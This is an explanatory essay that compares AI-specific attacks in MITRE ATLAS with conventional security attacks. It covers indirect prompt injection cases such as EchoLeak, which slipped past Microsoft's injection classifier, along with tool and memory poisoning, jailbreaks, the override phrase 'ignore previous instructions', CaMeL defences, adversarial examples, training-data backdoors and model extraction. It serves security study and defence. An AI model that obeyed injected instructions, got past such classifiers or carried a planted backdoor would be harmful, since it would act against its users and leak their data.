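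MITRE's references don't settle which techniques should count as matches. Drive-by Compromise, which has a reference, conventionally means that a website runs malicious code on a visitor's computer. The ATLAS version also covers an agent that fetches a web page containing a prompt injection. AI Agent Clickbait also involves an agent visiting a malicious page, but it has no reference. If the attack on an agent isn't analogous to the attack on a computer, Drive-by Compromise arguably shouldn't count as a match in its AI form, which would reduce the number of matches from 38 to 37.

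How a single attack is classified can therefore move the share from a little over a third to about half. The 50% figure includes both full and partial analogues, because a reference shows only that two entries correspond.

### What ATLAS leaves out

An AI system usually runs on ordinary computers, which an intruder can attack in ordinary ways. A rootkit, for instance, can hide malicious software from a machine's administrators whether or not the machine runs a model. ATT&CK has a technique called Rootkit, but ATLAS has no reference to it. MITRE intends the two catalogues to complement each other, so repeating everything in ATT&CK would make ATLAS much longer but not much more useful.

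The omissions do make the share of new techniques look larger than it is. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK, described by MITRE, has 227 techniques for company networks and cloud services, and the 28 references in ATLAS cover at most 28 of them, or 12%. A complete list of attacks on an AI system would contain the 73 techniques without a reference, plus every ATT&CK technique that works against the system. If *p* is the fraction of ATT&CK's techniques that do, the unmatched share of the full list is

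73 / (73 + 227*p*)

With *p* at 12%, this gives the original 72%. If half of ATT&CK's techniques apply, it falls to 39%, and if all of them do, to 24%. The 24% figure is too low for most systems. For example, MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of the catalogue, includes Communication Through Removable Media, which is of little use against a model in a distant data centre. *p* depends on the system, and would be higher for a company that runs models on its own servers than for one that only buys access to somebody else's.

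Recent additions to ATLAS show how much the choice of entries matters. Between 27 October and 5 November 2025, MITRE created five techniques that have ATT&CK references:

- Gather Victim Identity Information
- Process Discovery
- OS Credential Dumping
- Use Alternate Authentication Material
- Search Open Websites/Domains

Without them, 23 of 96 techniques (24%) would have a reference, instead of 28%. MITRE decided that autumn to include the theft of passwords from computer memory, but attackers were already doing it, and servers that ran models had always been vulnerable to it.

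The people who contribute to ATLAS may strengthen this effect, because researchers who specialise in the security of AI agents are more likely to submit an attack peculiar to agents than another case of a stolen password. MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to develop the agent techniques it added in September 2025. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, describes a case study that MITRE also added as a result of the collaboration. In it, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, for a supplier's bank details, and an outsider manipulates the assistant into giving a fraudulent answer without needing to break into anyone's account.

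MITRE's own testing also focuses mostly on AI-specific techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has been writing scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems so that defenders can practise against them. Its first scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots. This is a reasonable place to start because defenders already have plenty of exercises for conventional attacks.

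The October release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI. None of the 28 references point to them, because the ATLAS file dates from July. Future versions of ATLAS may have more references simply because of these additions, but a reference to one of them would show only that MITRE had listed the same recent behaviour twice. Anyone who repeats the count will need to check whether each ATT&CK technique describes a conventional attack.

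### Why published counts disagree

Published figures for the size of ATLAS vary widely, mostly because the catalogue is growing quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by a security company, gives 84 techniques, which falls between two of MITRE's own totals:

| Source | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| Vectra AI | 16 | 84 | Not given |
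| MITRE, July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The guide probably uses a release from the months between. The count also depends on whether it includes sub-techniques. In July 2026, the catalogue had 101 techniques, or 178 entries with sub-techniques included.

The catalogue's growth also doesn't measure how fast attackers invent techniques. Cost Harvesting, which covers running up a victim's bill for AI services, has been in ATLAS since 2021. In March 2026 MITRE added three sub-techniques to it, one of which, Resource-Intensive Queries, cites the 2020 paper on sponge examples.

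ATT&CK grows more slowly, but comparisons between the two catalogues often mix dates as well. Vectra AI gives ATT&CK "196+" techniques and 14 tactics. MITRE already had 211 techniques by April 2025, and the number of tactics has since risen to 15. The column totals on the 2023 poster add up to 227, which happens to be the number of techniques in the October 2026 release, but the sum counts a technique such as Valid Accounts once for every tactic it serves.

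The number of tactics in ATLAS has changed too. According to the creation dates in the data file, MITRE added Command and Control (communicating with compromised systems) in April 2024 and Lateral Movement (getting from one system to another) in October 2025. The second addition raised the total from 15 in the September 2025 release to 16 in the July 2026 release. Readers of a guide based on an older release could therefore think that ATLAS has no tactic for an intruder who moves between AI systems.

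## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection and other conventional attacks

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that developers know how to prevent. If the comparison holds, the share of ATLAS techniques with a conventional counterpart rises from 38% to about half.

### SQL injection and its cure

An online shop keeps its orders in a database and fetches them with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. For a customer called Anna, the query might be:

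`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Anna'`

The asterisk means "every column", so the database returns the full details of Anna's orders. A careless developer builds this query by pasting whatever the visitor typed between the quotation marks. An attacker can then type `Anna' OR '1'='1`, which produces:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Anna' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after "Anna" ends the name early, and the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition, and the attacker gets every customer's orders.

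In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The program then sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database treats that text only as data, so it looks for a customer whose name is `Anna' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type, because nothing they type can become a command.

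### An assistant that reads email

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread email. The assistant's software builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, her request and the text of the messages. In one of the messages, a stranger tells the assistant to forward her latest invoices to an outside address.

The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens. The developer can put labels around each email, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer and the user than an instruction in an email, so it may well ignore the stranger, depending on the wording and on what the model has learned. Parameterised queries work because the database never reads the values in their placeholders as commands, and a prompt has no equivalent placeholder.

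People tried from the start to separate instructions from data. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so, even when the prompt warned about such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and wished for an interface with separate fields for instructions and data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such fields and was still vulnerable. Goodside tried putting the text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer bypassed this. In April 2023, Willison added that separating instructions from data through "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

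In Goodside's examples the attacker types into the prompt himself, which is direct prompt injection. The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe this form systematically. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a place to leave text that the model will later retrieve. The paper found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, could pick up instructions from a web page open in the user's browser even if the user couldn't see them. Attackers could also use emails, shared code, images, or text that a user copies and pastes. The indirect form is more serious for most companies because it harms a user who has done nothing unusual.

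### The argument that the comparison misleads

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published the main case against the comparison on 8 December 2025. The author, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, is one of its technical directors. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. SQL injection belongs to a family of attacks in which a system executes data as instructions. Another member is the buffer overflow, in which too much input spills into memory that the program uses for something else.
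2. In all these systems, data and instructions are different kinds of thing. A database carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query.
3. The reliable defences enforce the difference. Parameterised queries do it for databases, and some ARM processors tag areas of memory by purpose.
4. A language model makes no such distinction. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
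5. Filters, special training and labels around the data therefore try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. They can make an attack harder, but they can't rule it out.
6. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure, and designers should plan for attacks that succeed.

David C worries that developers who expect prompt injection to be like SQL injection will buy a product that claims to stop it. He recommends limiting what the system can do, with the limits enforced by ordinary software rather than a model. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and he fears that companies will repeat that mistake with AI.

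The second premise is oversimplified, because instructions and data in a computer's memory are both just bytes, which is why buffer overflows are possible. Engineers added much of the separation later, so a technology that starts without a boundary can sometimes gain one. But a similar boundary is much harder to build for a model. A processor can copy or display bytes marked as data without running them, whereas a model can't summarise an email without letting its words influence the summary. David C is suitably cautious and says only that there's a "good chance" that no proper fix will ever exist.

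SQL injection is a partial analogue of prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he chose the name "prompt injection" because both attacks come from the same bad practice of joining trusted and untrusted text. In both, the attacker also wants the system to carry out a command that the attacker has no right to give. Only the defence against SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection.

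The email assistant and the online shop have the same flaw, in that neither keeps the distinction between data and instructions that its developer intended. Someone who takes David C's fourth premise strictly could object that the flaws differ, because a model that doesn't distinguish data from instructions can't confuse them, but the comparison depends only on the distinction the developer intended.

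### Planted text and cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, an attacker puts a script, a small program, into a web page that other people visit. In the stored form of the attack, he might post it as a product review. The site saves the review, and every later visitor's browser runs the script as if the site's owner had written it. The script can then use the visitor's login.

This is closer to indirect prompt injection than SQL injection is. The attacker leaves the text and goes away, somebody else triggers it, and one text can affect many people. It describes three kinds of planted text particularly well:

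- **Documents.** An attacker puts instructions in a file or web page that an assistant is likely to retrieve.
- **Memory.** Some assistants keep notes between conversations. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection could persist by getting itself copied into this memory. They also expected that email assistants could spread an injection from one user to another like a computer worm.
- **Tool descriptions.** An agent relies on short descriptions to know what each of its tools does. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a description, so the agent may read them before it has used the tool.

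Sites usually defend against cross-site scripting by escaping, which replaces characters that could begin a command, such as `<`, with codes that the browser displays but doesn't act on. This works because only certain characters can begin a command. An instruction to a model can be an ordinary English sentence, which has no special characters to replace.

Websites also use content security policies, which limit where a page may load images and scripts from. These policies give AI assistants some protection because they restrict what an assistant's answer can make the browser do, whatever the model has read. Stored cross-site scripting is a partial analogue of prompt injection. The comparison explains how the injected text reaches its victim and why it can stay there, but not how to make the text harmless.

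### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a folder of billing records. A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Users lacked that permission, but they could choose where the compiler saved its output. If a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called this a confused deputy, a program that has authority for one purpose and inadvertently lets someone else use it for another.

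The email assistant is in much the same position, because it can open the employee's mailbox and the stranger can't. This comparison explains better than the one with SQL injection why the same injected sentence does little harm through an assistant that can only write summaries and a great deal through one that can send messages.

David C prefers this comparison, with one reservation. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the compiler save the user's output with her permissions instead of its own. But he considers a language model "inherently confusable", because an attacker can mislead it about the whole task, not just one file name.

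He does pass on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading the stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This protects the mailbox however cleverly the stranger writes, but it rules out much of what people want from an assistant. The employee might reasonably ask it to read a supplier's question, look up the answer in her files and reply, but the rule would block the lookup because the supplier has no access to those files.

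The confused deputy is the closest analogue, but it is still only a partial one. The defence against it works for actions, though it makes the system considerably less useful. It doesn't protect the summary, which the stranger can distort without using anyone else's authority.

### Phishing

Prompt injection resembles phishing, in which the attacker persuades a victim instead of breaking software. Pixel Envy's short blog post *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3* likens malicious prompts to social engineering, the practice of tricking people into breaking security rules.

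Lists of forbidden phrases work badly against prompt injection. A filter can block "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can always reword the request, just as a fraudster can invent another story. For the same reason, training helps but doesn't solve the problem. Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of injections still fails as a security measure, because attackers will keep looking for the other 1%.

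Prompt injection differs from phishing in what the victim can do. An employee usually knows which messages come from outside and can telephone the supposed sender. A model has only the text in its prompt, unless somebody gives it a way to check. Two copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, while employees differ from one another, so an attacker with his own account can practise on the product before he sends the email.

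A password manager defends against phishing without relying on anyone's judgement, and software that checks where an agent is about to send data does a similar job. Staff training and sender checks carry over less well to agents, so phishing is another partial analogue of prompt injection.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025, combines elements of all four. An outsider could send an employee an email that read like ordinary business correspondence but contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Their software would then fetch the image without the employee clicking anything, which sent the details to the attacker.

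*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before announcing it publicly in June, and had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The flaw was therefore demonstrated on a real product but is not known to have been used in a crime. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

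Reddy and Gujral match each step to a standard list of web security risks published by OWASP, a non-profit. They class the email as injection, and they class retrieving an outsider's text alongside internal files as broken access control. The last step counts as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to request an address the attacker chose. Copilot's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but a permitted Microsoft service would pass the request on.

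The match is looser than it seems, because some of the categories, such as "insecure design", would fit almost any attack. But the later steps have conventional remedies. Microsoft could close the relay or stop its software from loading outside images, without changing the model. The first step is unfamiliar. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, and the researchers got past it by writing as though to a human reader. The flaw also has conventional classifications in the official records, under injection in general in GCVE (2025) and under command injection in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

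Conventional monitoring may not catch such a leak. In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the data was sent from the AI service's own systems, so a company might find no trace of the leak on the victim's computer.

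### Conventional protection around the model

Security engineers can accept that nobody knows how to make the model safe and still reply that their principles work around it. The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025. It builds on Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, who proposed dividing the work between two models. Suppose a user asks for a meeting reminder to go to Bob, whose address is in her latest email:

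1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and picks out the address. It has no tools, so instructions in the email can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. The address came from an email, so the software labels it untrusted.
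4. Before the reminder goes out, the software checks a policy. If Bob's address isn't on a trusted list, it can ask the user to approve the message.

The division between the two models stops an email from adding steps to the plan. But a malicious email could still supply the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and Willison's original pattern did not prevent this. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch the substitution. They use information-flow tracking, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

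CaMeL even has some long-known flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that begins by assuming a customer is rich and changes the answer to "no" if her balance is low. CaMeL labels the answer as secret only when the program changes it, so a rich customer's answer stays unlabelled and the program can email it to an attacker. The paper traces this leak to a classic example from the early literature on information flow.

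*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports another familiar mistake in systems where several agents work together. In the demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised, and pasted the summary into its instructions to a third agent that sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL, but the third treated everything from the coordinator as trusted, so an instruction planted in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider.

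Here an agent makes the same mistake as the careless developer from the online shop, and the remedy is similar. In one version, called multi-CaMeL, one agent sends another a fixed instruction and passes any untrusted values through a separate channel, much as a parameterised query does.

They tested it on an extended form of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. Each figure in the table is the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the injection succeeded:

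| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In a large separate test, attackers who adapted to their target beat every leading model, so Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the first column as a sign that better training is solving the problem without CaMeL. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too, and its low figure probably isn't a sign of good security.

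### What the protection costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful, though studies disagree about how much:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%).
- Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, it completed 32 and 34 of 48 attempts and a few attacks got through. With them on, no attack succeeded in the completed runs, but both models managed only 18 of 48.
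- Peters-Gill and colleagues used another benchmark, of industrial maintenance work. CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL took off another 3.2 points on average.

The last result looks better partly because Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't enable any policies, and Garby and colleagues found that policies reduced performance the most. The first two sources also propose rivals to CaMeL, which creates some incentive to show its weaknesses. The performance loss seems to shrink as models improve, since a stronger planner is better at writing a program for data it hasn't seen.

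The protection also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. The increase is even larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner has to write long programs that allow for everything the screen might show.

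CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that forge data instead of giving instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Normal policies only reduced the rate to 23.1%, because CaMeL lost track of some untrusted values. A strict version stopped every attack, but the paper predicts that complete policies will be much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL's policies judge one action at a time, so they can't easily express rules about a whole task, such as requiring that some step eventually happen. If the policies are too cautious, users get so many approval requests that they may start accepting them without reading them.

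Two gaps would remain even with perfect policies. First, CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could reach the planning model directly. Second, some users ask an agent to follow whatever instructions are in a document. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a formally verified system, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The software tracked where the payment details came from, but the user had asked it to rely on that source.

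CaMeL is close to a parameterised query for agents. The agent's plan corresponds to the SQL command, and an email it processes corresponds to a parameter. But a database can look up a name without interpreting it, while a model has to interpret an email to summarise it. So although CaMeL can stop text in a stranger's email from making the agent forward invoices, it can't stop that text from making the summary false. SQL injection is therefore only a partial analogue, although conventional security principles can prevent much of the damage from prompt injection.

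### Jailbreaks

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and Reddy and Gujral list a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as an example of prompt injection. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Greshake and colleagues describe early jailbreaks in which users made up a scenario where ChatGPT had no restrictions, or asked it to simulate a "developer mode". The attacker in a typical jailbreak is the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules, while in indirect prompt injection an outsider makes the assistant act against its user.

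Direct prompt injection lies between the two. In September 2022, Twitter users made a recruitment company's bot post nonsense by telling it to ignore its instructions. They overrode the company's prompt, but OpenAI hadn't trained the model to refuse requests for nonsense. An attacker can also combine the methods by putting a jailbreak inside an injected email.

The term "jailbreak" comes from phones, whose owners jailbreak them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Jailbreaking an AI model has a similar aim but little else in common with this. A phone jailbreak normally exploits a specific programming error, which the manufacturer can correct. A model's refusals are tendencies it acquired in training, so there may be no single error to correct.

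A closer match is the caller who invents a story to get confidential information out of a clerk. He also wants something the rules forbid and relies on a listener who can't verify his story. Companies protect themselves by checking callers' identities and keeping information from clerks who don't need it. An AI company can check who its users are, but that doesn't show why they want the answer. It also can't easily withhold knowledge the model has already learned, because a model doesn't store each fact in a separate file that the company could lock.

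Jailbreaks thus have at most a partial conventional analogue, and even that depends on the debatable view that a model's trained refusals and a person's judgement are the same kind of weakness. Defences against prompt injection don't address jailbreaks either. CaMeL, for example, protects a trusted user's request from untrusted text, but in a jailbreak the attack comes from the user's request.

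## Attacks that exploit what a model has learned

Some attacks on AI need neither a programming error nor a planted instruction. They exploit the numbers that a model acquired in training, known as its weights or parameters. An attacker can search for inputs that the model misjudges, tamper with the data it learns from, copy it, or find out whose records its developer used. These are the strongest candidates for techniques without a conventional analogue, and MITRE gives none of them an ATT&CK reference:

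| Attack | What the attacker wants | Entry in ATLAS | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A wrong answer to an input he controls | Evade AI Model | Realized |
| Data poisoning | A model that behaves as he chooses | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model | Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a record was in the training data | Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |

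Researchers were studying such attacks long before ChatGPT. *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2023) reviews 860 papers from 2000 to 2021 and lists 102 attacks. It also observes that ATT&CK and CWE don't cover the security of AI systems. But an attack missing from both can still closely resemble attacks found elsewhere in security.

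### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photos with and without a stop sign. To train it, a developer measures each wrong answer with a loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse, and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker can turn this around. He leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photo to push the loss up, by choosing the change *d* that maximises

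*L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with |*d*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ *e* for every *i*

Here *x* is the original photo as a list of brightness values, *f* is the model, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the loss. The limit *e* applies to each value separately and keeps the change too small for a person to notice.

A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each brightness value by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose it has 1,000 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. He darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, so each change lowers the total by 0.001. Together they lower it by

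1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

The attack lowers a photo's score from 0.6 to −0.4, so the model no longer detects a stop sign. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes would cancel out. With ten values instead of 1,000, even the best attack would move the score by only 0.01. The attacker needs to change many values and know which way to change each one.

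Modern image models often behave almost linearly over such small changes, even though they aren't linear. As with sponge examples, an attacker can calculate the best changes if he has a copy of the model, or test many variants if he doesn't. He can also train a stand-in model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the target. MITRE lists all three methods under Craft Adversarial Data, along with manual changes. It labels only the manual method Realized. The other three are still labelled Demonstrated, so manual trial and error seems to have been enough for real attackers so far.

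Attacks on spam filters are the clear precedent. In the early 2000s, email providers adopted filters that learned from examples how strongly each word suggests spam. Spammers responded by misspelling suspicious words and adding paragraphs of innocent ones. The added paragraphs are another example of the linear case, since each harmless word lowers the score slightly and enough of them get the message through. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington analysed this mathematically as a game between the spammer and the filter.

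The attack is therefore older than modern AI, but such a filter is a small learned model, so it can't serve as the conventional analogue. A fairer comparison is a malware scanner that looks for signatures, which are fragments of code from known malicious programs. An attacker can scramble or compress a program to remove these fragments without changing what it does. ATT&CK covers this as obfuscation. The usual remedy is to run the suspicious program in an isolated environment and watch what it does.

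That remedy works just as well when the scanner is an AI model. Evading an AI malware scanner has a full analogue in evading a conventional one, because the attacker has the same aim and both scanners classify a program by features that he can change without changing its behaviour.

A photo has no behaviour for defenders to monitor. The correct answer is what a person would see in it, and developers use a model because nobody can write a rule for that. Checking the input's format doesn't help either, since the altered photo is still a valid photo. In adversarial training, developers add altered photos, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. This makes the attack harder, but it normally doesn't prove that no other small change will work.

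Adversarial examples against models that interpret images or sound have no conventional analogue. They work because many imperceptible changes add up to a large one, a flaw with no obvious counterpart in conventional software. Signature evasion also exploits a detector that relies on the wrong features, but that description is too broad to make the two attacks analogous, since it would also cover a person wearing a disguise.

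MITRE's Evade AI Model also includes deepfakes that get past face recognition. These are more like forged documents, since a good deepfake would fool a person too.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, attackers tamper with a model's training data by altering examples, giving them wrong labels or adding their own. Some want to make the model perform worse in general, while others want to plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

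Language models are exposed to data poisoning because developers collect much of their training data from the public web. Image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and MITRE describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and put their own images there.

Researchers used to measure how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. Earlier work, for example, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly, Rando and colleagues used in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

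The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

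The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 weren't enough. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

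The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other backdoors. In one, a trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

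These results don't show that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor in a commercial product:

- The main experiment used gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers. More complicated behaviour might need more documents.
- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger.
- Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive.
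- In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues show that a larger training set offers less protection than people assumed. The attacker needs to plant about the same number of documents whatever the size of the set, and a larger set gives him more places to plant them. They also point out that the defender has an advantage, because he can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

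### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a famous conventional backdoor in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a lecture he published in 1984. He altered a compiler in two ways:

1. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password.
2. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to the new version.

Thompson could then remove the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new copy of the compiler would still contain the backdoor.

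A poisoned model presents much the same problem. A reviewer can read all the code that trained the model and runs it without finding the backdoor, because a clean model uses the same code. The backdoor is in the weights, but no single weight means "produce gibberish after this phrase", and a reviewer can't read 13 billion numbers as if they were instructions.

Even a slightly unusual trigger is practically impossible to guess, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> three-token sequences. Researchers are working on better ways to search, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there isn't one. Filtering the training data should catch documents full of gibberish but may miss subtler poison. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that taught a model responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data.

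Unlike a learned backdoor, Thompson's consisted of instructions, which a patient expert could find in the finished compiler. David A. Wheeler later developed a more systematic check, which uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its source code. If the process is repeatable and the source code is really that of the suspect compiler, the result should match it bit for bit, and any difference needs an explanation.

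Developers can't check a model for a backdoor by rebuilding it. If they train again on the same data, the new model learns the same backdoor. The weights also change when the data is different, and often even when it is the same, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the original.

Thompson's attack is a partial analogue of a learned backdoor. Both attackers want hidden behaviour that only they can trigger, and both exploit people's trust in a product whose ingredients they can't fully check. Some conventional measures help prevent the delivery of poisoned data. If a dataset's publisher includes a digital fingerprint of each picture, a developer can detect whether the new owner of an expired domain has replaced one. But a fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed, so it doesn't help if a document was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it.

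MITRE added a related technique in July 2026, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, that is much easier to check for. The attacker alters the template that arranges text before it reaches the model, without changing the weights. Some file formats store this template alongside the weights. A reviewer who knows where to look can read it like any other configuration file.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

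Companies often keep a model's weights secret and sell only its answers. For a simple model, the answers give the weights away. Take a linear model with two weights and a constant:

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*

An attacker asks for *f*(0, 0) and gets 3, so *b* is 3. He asks for *f*(1, 0) and gets 5, so *w*<sub>1</sub> is 2. He asks for *f*(0, 1) and gets 2.5, so *w*<sub>2</sub> is −0.5, and he now has an exact copy of the model. Copying a linear model with *n* weights and a constant takes *n* + 1 such queries.

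Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this to neural networks, which consist of layers of units. In the networks they studied, each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. The output therefore changes in straight lines, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker can work out a unit's weights by locating one of its bends and measuring how the slope changes there. Once he has the whole first layer, he can subtract its effect and start on the next.

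Researchers copied a network that recognised handwritten digits and had about 100,000 parameters. It took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

That is a tiny network by current standards. At the same 30 queries per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would require 3 trillion queries. The attacker also had to know the network's structure, choose its inputs freely, and receive very precise scores. Researchers have since been trying to remove these conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the need to know the structure, and it cites attacks that use only the model's final label instead of its scores. But exact copies of large language models still seem far off.

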